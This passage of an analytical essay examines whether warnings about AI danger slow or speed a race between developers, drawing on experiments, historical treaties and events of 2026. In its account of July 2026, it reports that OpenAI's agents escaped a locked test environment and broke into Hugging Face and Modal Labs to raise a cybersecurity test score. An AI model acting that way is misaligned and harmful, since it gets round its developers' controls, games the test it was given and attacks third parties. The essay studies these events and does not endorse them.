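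The games also have no prize that a player can win by being the least careful. A player who gives nothing keeps some money but doesn't gain power over the others. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment has a prize but no shared loss. A test of an AI race would need both, and no well-known experiment combines them.

### Strategy exercises with an AI race

Role-playing exercises combine a prize with a shared catastrophe, but with less experimental control. In *Intelligence Rising*, small teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, all trying to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams can use their research capacity for safety or capability. In the last stage, a dice roll determines whether the AI they have built is safe, with better odds for teams that have done safety work.

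*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 simulation games of AI races played between 2020 and 2024. When research was public, the companies in the games almost always ended up racing. They told governments how important safety was, but often neglected it until the end or tried to get others to pay for it. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

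Few games produced an agreement to slow down. When one did, the organisers asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put effort into inspections. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated anyway. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict verification.

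Most of these players had heard warnings about the dangers of AI. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and some took place at conferences where concern about AI catastrophe is common. People who know about the danger can evidently still race when they play the role of a competitor.

Yet the exercise cannot show how much a warning changes a race, because the organisers never compared games with and without one. They also judged the results of the players' moves and wrote the report themselves, partly from memory, and they completed their standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. They designed the rules so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so the races in the games are weak evidence about real companies, though the players' frequent cheating is harder to attribute to the rules alone.

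### What danger messages do to public support for racing

Survey experiments can isolate a warning's effect on opinion, but not on developers. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from January 2019, describes one in which Americans first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. The first urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

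The Musk version reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The other two had little effect. None of them backfired, and even the article that called for racing did not noticeably increase support for it. But respondents read that an arms race might cause a war, so the message presented racing as the danger. A report that an AI agent has escaped its developer's control doesn't present racing that way, so readers may conclude that their own country should get the technology first.

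Of the people who wanted the United States to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted it to invest more in military AI.

American poll results depend on whether the question asks people to choose between leading in AI and having stricter rules. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults about the United States leading the world in AI development, only 22% said that this was not too important or not at all important. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), voters had to choose, and most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. After the next incident, politicians can cite polls to support either racing or slowing down.

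### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

Historical cases involve higher stakes than any experiment, but they have no control groups. The clearest case of public evidence of danger leading to a treaty between rivals is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The evidence was strong and easy to understand. After the contamination of 1954, scientists traced radioactive fallout into rain, milk and children's bones. Researchers found rising amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in baby teeth that volunteers had collected in St Louis. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Fallout was also a shared hazard, since it drifted across borders and fell on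 the countries that produced it.

But the treaty came nine years after the 1954 accident, and those years included the testing rush of 1958 and the busiest year of nuclear testing in history, 1962. By 1963, the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments, and President Kennedy hoped a ban would make it harder for more countries, especially China, to build a bomb.

The treaty banned only the tests that both sides could easily detect. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from abroad by sampling the air, as American aircraft had done after the first Soviet test in 1949. Underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes. For a complete ban, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three, so they gave up on a complete ban.

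Testing therefore continued underground. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States carried out 45 tests in 1964, compared with 32 in 1957. It conducted about 640 more before stopping in 1992, and the Soviet Union conducted almost 500 more. Kennedy had won over his military chiefs partly by promising a vigorous underground programme. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told senators that the treaty would help the United States keep its technological lead, because it had more experience of underground testing than the Soviet Union.

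The evidence about fallout contributed greatly to the sharp drop in fallout after the treaty took effect, but it did little to slow the arms race. The two governments accepted a limit that removed the danger to health, that each could verify from its own territory, and that hindered their weapons designers fairly little. Because atmospheric tests both produced the most fallout and were the easiest to detect, the case doesn't show which of these features mattered most.

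### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have also paused research on much weaker evidence. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. Within two years others had found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species, and many laboratories could use the method.

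In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. They admitted that their request was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

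Nobody had fallen ill, so the evidence of danger alone cannot explain the pause. Researchers gave up little by pausing, because the main restrictions lasted about seven months and there was not yet an industry to lose money from them. Genentech, which set out to sell products of the technique, began in 1976. Most of the researchers knew one another and depended on a few public funders, above all the US National Institutes of Health, which made the Asilomar recommendations conditions of its grants. A laboratory that defied the pause would also have struggled to publish its results, which is what researchers were competing to do.

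The prospect of regulation also gave the scientists a reason to hold back. Lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they could be liable for accidents, and many believed that outsiders would impose harsher rules if they failed to write their own. Landowners who expected regulation cut their trees early, but these scientists held back because doing so could influence the rules.

Researchers also had a way to make the work safer fairly quickly. They could use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory and match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, so the pause had a purpose and a plausible end. Officials relaxed the rules when later work suggested that most of the fears had been exaggerated.

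The pause relied on a norm among scientists who wanted to publish, so it did not restrain those who worked in secret. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting, but around the same time their government was setting up a secret organisation, Biopreparat, that would use the new genetics to develop weapons.

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. This was the most complete act of restraint among the three historical cases, and the United States did it without waiting for the Soviet Union.

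Nixon gave danger as a reason, saying that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The danger was shared because an epidemic could spread back to the country that started it. Public alarm had also been growing. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing site in Utah, and in July 1969 a leak on the Japanese island of Okinawa made about two dozen Americans ill.

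Both accidents, however, involved nerve agents, which are chemical weapons. In the same announcement, Nixon promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, and the country kept a large stockpile of them for decades. The strength of the evidence can't explain why he abolished biological weapons, which had caused neither accident, but kept chemical ones.

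Military value explains it better. Armed forces saw chemical weapons as a useful deterrent against an enemy that had them too. Biological weapons took days to work, depended on the weather and added little to what nuclear weapons could already do. They were also cheap, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that perfecting them would only show poorer countries how to threaten the United States. The United States already had more powerful weapons, so it stood to gain if nobody developed biological ones.

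Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons required no trust or inspections, because it made sense for the United States whatever its rival did. The Soviet Union did not follow. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no system of inspection, and then greatly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the programme, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement, which suggests that rivals may not believe in restraint they cannot check.

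### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Danger was present in all three cases, but the rivals also had other reasons to find restraint acceptable.

| | What they gave up | Could others check? | Did it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1963 test ban** | Tests they could mostly do underground | Yes, from abroad | Yes |
| **1974 DNA pause** | Some months of research | Partly, through funders and journals | Yes |
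| **1969 renunciation** | Weapons of little military use | No | No |

AI most clearly fails to meet the condition that rivals lose little by holding back. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon. A state loses little by giving up a poor weapon, but a company that stops improving its models loses customers, investors and perhaps a decisive capability.

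A narrower limit would require developers to give up less, but it could fail as the test ban did. AI's equivalent of an underground test is a model that a company uses internally and never releases. Rules that covered only public releases would protect the public from some dangers but let companies privately use their best models to build better ones. Such rules might even suit the leading developer, as the treaty suited McNamara.

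Checking compliance with an agreement is harder for AI than for atmospheric explosions and probably easier than for biological weapons. The largest data centres are too big to hide easily, but it takes evaluators working inside the companies to tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Governments have not admitted foreign inspectors to their AI laboratories, and in 1963 the Soviet Union refused inspections that would have involved only a few visits a year to look for signs of explosions.

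Nobody knows how capable AI has to become before people lose control of it, or whether there is a single threshold. In Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, groups failed until uncertainty about the threshold had shrunk to about five chips either side of 150. METR's estimates of how much faster one company was improving its models varied widely, though that is far easier to measure than the point at which control fails. A warning that a specific ability makes a model unsafe to use without a specific safeguard would give rivals more to coordinate on than a general alarm. The scientists at Asilomar agreed on roughly this kind of rule for each class of experiment. Such a warning would work only if rivals accepted the same tests.

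AI shares two features with these cases that favour restraint. Few developers are at the frontier, just as few laboratories could do the riskiest DNA experiments in 1974, although no single funder can set conditions for all the AI developers. If the worst warnings are right, uncontrolled AI would also harm its makers at least as surely as an epidemic would harm the country that released it. In 1969, however, that argument supported a decision that required little sacrifice for other reasons. Danger alone has not yet led any government to give up a technology that it expected to be decisive.

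The United States also believed it was ahead in 1963, and its nuclear arsenal made biological weapons unnecessary in 1969. The leading AI companies, by contrast, are only months apart, and the best Chinese models are not far behind them. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players acted unsafely most consistently after seeing a rival take a risk, and developers this close together can see one another's every release.

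## What happened to the race after the public alarm of September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the four leading American AI companies publicly agreed, within about a day, that AI development should slow down. Each had now heard the others admit the same worry, which should make joint restraint easier. The next twelve weeks are too short a period to settle how warnings affect a race, but they show who changed their plans and what reasons people gave.

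### From a break-in to a call for restraint

The alarm began with an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The pause was a direct response to danger, though any company that had lost control of its agents would need to stop and find out why.

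A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement did not ask for a stop or a pause. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, among the signatories.

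On the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them (nearly a quarter) anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total passed 1,200 within a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

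That point came about six weeks later, in early September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. The headline of Chivers (2026), *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, comes from Coxon's description of the rush to self-improving superintelligence. According to Martin, Coxon also warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the claim.

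Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

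Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Elon Musk and Google also agreed. Google's Demis Hassabis had already been open to a joint pause in January.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was skeptical of the call to slow down, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can benefit when everybody slows down together, because its rivals have less chance to catch up. That motive cannot explain why the trailing companies agreed, or why Anthropic later slowed down on its own.

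### Washington's answer

On 13 September, two days before Amodei's essay came out, President Trump dismissed fears of extinction. When reporters asked him about the calls for a slowdown, he said that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins with AI wins". He said there could be guardrails, but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen".

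Trump denied that AI was dangerous and gave the rival as his reason for racing. In the decision rule, a leader who doesn't believe a warning leaves every risk unchanged, so the gain from racing stays at +4.6 and the race continues as before. His remarks could still have affected the race by changing other people's expectations. A Chinese official who was unsure whether the United States would ever pace itself had less reason to expect it after 13 September than before.

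American antitrust law was also an obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition, and an agreement to improve products more slowly might count as one. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

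On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now runs Musk's AI business. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the problem in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators.

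The dispute discourages joint restraint, because companies that fear a lawsuit will limit themselves to steps each can take alone. In Gan's model, joint restraint reduces the danger far more than one lab slowing down by itself.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it is voluntary. Gan observed that it leaves the companies free to go as fast as they like.

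The signatories read the accord differently from the government. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, which suggests he saw little left to do. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said at the same event that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

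The Accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors inside every company could make it harder for one of them to race in secret, which helps rivals pace each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though none of these measures slows development directly.

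### What China said and what its labs released

China's best-known official statements that autumn were about controlling AI. On 3 November its economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published the same month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

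An essay in *Qiushi* shows what the Party is willing to have its officials read, but not what the government has told its laboratories to do. Still, the essay doesn't fit the prediction that the American alarm would make Beijing publicly demand a faster race.

The two governments also talked. At a summit in September they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions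 made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks mentions that agreement. (Barely two months separate these guardrails from Trump's complaint about the people asking for them, so his position may be less fixed than it sounded in September.)

Chinese companies kept releasing models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, three months after Kimi K3, and published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in November. Alibaba followed in mid-November with Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the best American models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models.

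Moonshot did respond to one danger. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. The earlier model had scored 33%, so the new one still improved by 48 percentage points. There is no sign that the precaution delayed the release.

The American rule on remote access to chips will make it hard to tell how the public alarm affected Chinese labs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access completely. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, the shortage of chips will be a more likely cause than the warnings in *Qiushi*.

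### Which companies changed what they did

The other companies gave up little by agreeing with Amodei. The table lists what each side said about slowing down separately from the changes it is known to have made.

| | Position on slowing down | Known changes that bear on speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Called for it | Delayed a training run, paused general releases of new advanced models, introduced a waiting period |
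| **OpenAI** | Agreed | Paused training in July, after its own incident |
| **Google and xAI** | Agreed | No comparable step |
| **US government** | Refused, citing China | None; signed an Accord without speed limits |
| **Chinese government** | Called for human control | None; promised legislation |

Amodei revealed in his second essay, on 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would wait longer if it needed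 to.

This delay is the opposite of a backfire. We know of a specific decision about a specific training run and the reason for it, which is the kind of evidence we would need to show a backfire. The evidence is imperfect. Anthropic would want to protect its weights even if AI were perfectly safe, because a thief could sell them to a rival. A company that postpones one training run can also use the chips for other research, so the delay may set it back by less than six weeks.

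Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause in releases alone would still let the company use its models internally, much as the 1963 treaty allowed underground nuclear tests.

The new waiting period addresses that gap. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. If it trained four such models a year, it would keep its newest model out of that work for eight weeks. This would delay the research by less than eight weeks, because Anthropic can continue it with the previous model. But the rule covers internal use, which few other proposals address, and the evaluators now working inside the company could check whether Anthropic follows it.

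OpenAI's most visible decision was to delay selling shares to the public until it could, in Altman's words, "make confident safety decisions". A listed company answers to shareholders who may sell if growth slows, so staying private could make a later slowdown easier. But OpenAI was meanwhile reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and investors on that scale also want growth. On the day it signed the Accord, OpenAI also presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

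Basu mentions a New York Times report from that day, which said OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other companies. If so, the internal warnings had less effect than the public incident, partly because a real break-in is stronger evidence than a prediction of one. Another reason may be that a public failure embarrasses a company, worries its customers and lets its rivals see that it knows about the danger.

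### Why a fast November proves little

Two months after the calls for restraint, AI seemed to be advancing faster than ever. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At the earlier trend of 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take more than four months. About a week later, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2.

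A longer comparison supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a score of 154 for Gemini 3 Pro, which held the record in November 2025. The top score therefore rose by 20 points in just under a year. At first glance, the companies seem to have called for a slowdown and then sped up.

The dates do not support that reading, because Claude Fable 5.2 came out only 58 days after Amodei's essay. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, according to a forum post by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. If Anthropic trained a new model from scratch for this release, it must have started by early August, or earlier if it left time for testing. It could instead have added only later stages of training to an older model, which takes less time, but much of the work would still have come before the alarm.

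OpenAI's case is clearer. On 8 September it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The same post includes a guess that the model behind the solution was GPT-6.2 Astra, or another that shared its first stage of training. If that guess is right, OpenAI had finished the most expensive part of building its November model before Amodei published anything about pacing.

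The post also offers an ordinary explanation for the sharp improvement that Cotra and Denain measured in OpenAI's training since February. OpenAI had struggled for two years to make the first stage of training work at a larger scale. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had solved the problem, it could apply all that research to chips it already had. This explanation is a guess from public information, but it doesn't depend on a warning having sped up OpenAI's work.

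AI progress has also sped up without any public alarm. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models.

The same slow timetable would hide a slowdown. At 20 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 2.3 points on the index. Epoch AI's margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4, almost seven points. Anthropic's delay could be real and costly without showing up in the scores. In any case, it will affect a model that nobody outside the company has seen yet.

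Comparing companies doesn't help much either, because all four leading American companies endorsed the warning over a single weekend. Chinese labs might have served as the comparison if the chip rule hadn't arrived in November.

### What the chief scientists proposed to measure

The companies noticed the problem of measurement themselves. On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts unseen data). In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he admitted that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed "common limits", under which each developer would commit not to go below a certain loss until researchers had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written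 reasoning.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve "in kind", a small example of one rival answering another's openness with its own. A month earlier, Anthropic had redacted much of what METR learned about the company's acceleration.

Kaplan doubted that a limit on pretraining loss would be enough by itself, because it would not cover reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarises the argument, companies held to such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also look for better training methods while the limit was in place. A badly chosen limit might then produce a burst of progress as soon as it was lifted, or shift the race to work that is harder to monitor.

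A shared limit on loss would also be hard to apply equally across companies, because loss is usually averaged per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss. As an invented example, suppose two equally good models each make 100 units of prediction error on the same page. The model that divides the page into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, while the one that divides it into 130 has a loss of about 0.77. A rule against training below a loss of 0.8 would stop only the second model's developer.

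Loss and capability scores can also give different results on whether there has been an acceleration. OpenAI's loss breaks sharply from its earlier trend in 2026, while two capability indices do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from METR researchers that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Until somebody resolves this discrepancy, people can argue either way about whether the race sped up in 2026 by choosing the measure that supports their view.

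Spending is also hard to interpret. Fortune reported that Anthropic's filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. No company planning to stop would promise that much, but the figure is a running total of long contracts, so it doesn't show how the company responded to that autumn's events. Computing power is also a poor guide to the speed of development. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, that outsiders usually overestimate this number, and that better algorithms have contributed more than bigger machines to recent progress.

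Data on testing time are the scarcest, because the leading companies don't regularly publish how long they test each model. Anthropic's figure of 14 days may become the first that outsiders can track from one model to the next.

### How the four mechanisms fared

No well-known statement from these months gives the danger of AI as a reason to build it faster. The closest is a second-hand account. According to Chivers, Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic, said the company was racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed itself to be the only responsible laboratory. This matches the first mechanism exactly, but Coxon was describing a belief that Anthropic held before the alarm. That belief would explain why the company was in the race, but not why it would have sped up in September.

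In his second essay, Amodei rejected the description. He wrote that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", means adopting good practices that rivals then have to copy, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in that practice.

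He also conceded that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues from this that if Anthropic has to lead in order to set an example, it pulls its rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz believes that even the best safety practices are inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. The objection applies to Anthropic's whole history, and the training delay is slight evidence against it, since a company that cared only about staying ahead would not have given up six weeks.

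A version of the argument about a more dangerous rival persisted after the alarm. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The programmer Simon Willison recounts that Amodei had made the same argument in July, before the employees' statement came out. So fear of China limited how far the warning could slow Anthropic, but the warning does not seem to have increased that fear.

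In September, companies had little reason to rush ahead of restrictions. The president had rejected a slowdown, the Accord was voluntary, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had little chance of passing soon. The incentive may grow in 2027. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift after the midterm elections, and that calls for restrictions are building. Amodei has asked Congress for speed limits on AI that improves AI, which could tempt developers to automate their research before any limits take effect. Anthropic knew its own proposals better than any other developer did, but it delayed a training run instead of speeding up.

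The third mechanism had more opportunity to operate, because the proposals for restraint also contained a lot of information about capability. Pachocki suggested a limit, but he also predicted that "further transformative capabilities" would appear once a model's loss, on OpenAI's scale, fell to between about 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks that a burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027, Lorica reports. A cautious reader would see those numbers as the point at which to slow down, but they also give a laboratory a few months behind a rough idea of where to find the next large gains, from someone who has probably seen more of the evidence than anybody else. It is too early for a competitor to have trained a model in response, and the published reply so far, from Kaplan, offered data and asked for better limits.

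Trump treated AI as decisive when he said that whoever wins with AI wins. He may well have taken the summer's incidents as further proof of American strength, but he didn't say so. He had long described AI as a contest with China, and in September he said nothing that tied the need for speed to the danger.

Fatalism was weaker after the alarm than before it, at least among those who wrote about it. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that some people see building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and he called this "fundamentally the wrong way" to see it. He thinks the odds depend on how carefully developers work. Developers who believe this have a reason to slow down even if others won't, but that belief may also make them too confident that their own company has the risk under control.

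The restraining case did better than any of the four, but in a limited way. The clearest slowdowns came from the company whose agents had escaped and the one that had called for pacing. Both were close to the front, where a company could absorb a few weeks' delay. Neither gave up a product it was already selling or said it would stop if a rival pulled ahead. Google and xAI agreed that the race should slow but have announced no comparable slowdown.

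We will learn more from the next few months than from the last few. If other companies overtake Anthropic during its six-week delay, its leaders will find the next delay much harder to justify to new shareholders. If OpenAI or Google postpones a training run of its own, that would be the first sign that restraint can spread from one rival to another, as recklessness did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.
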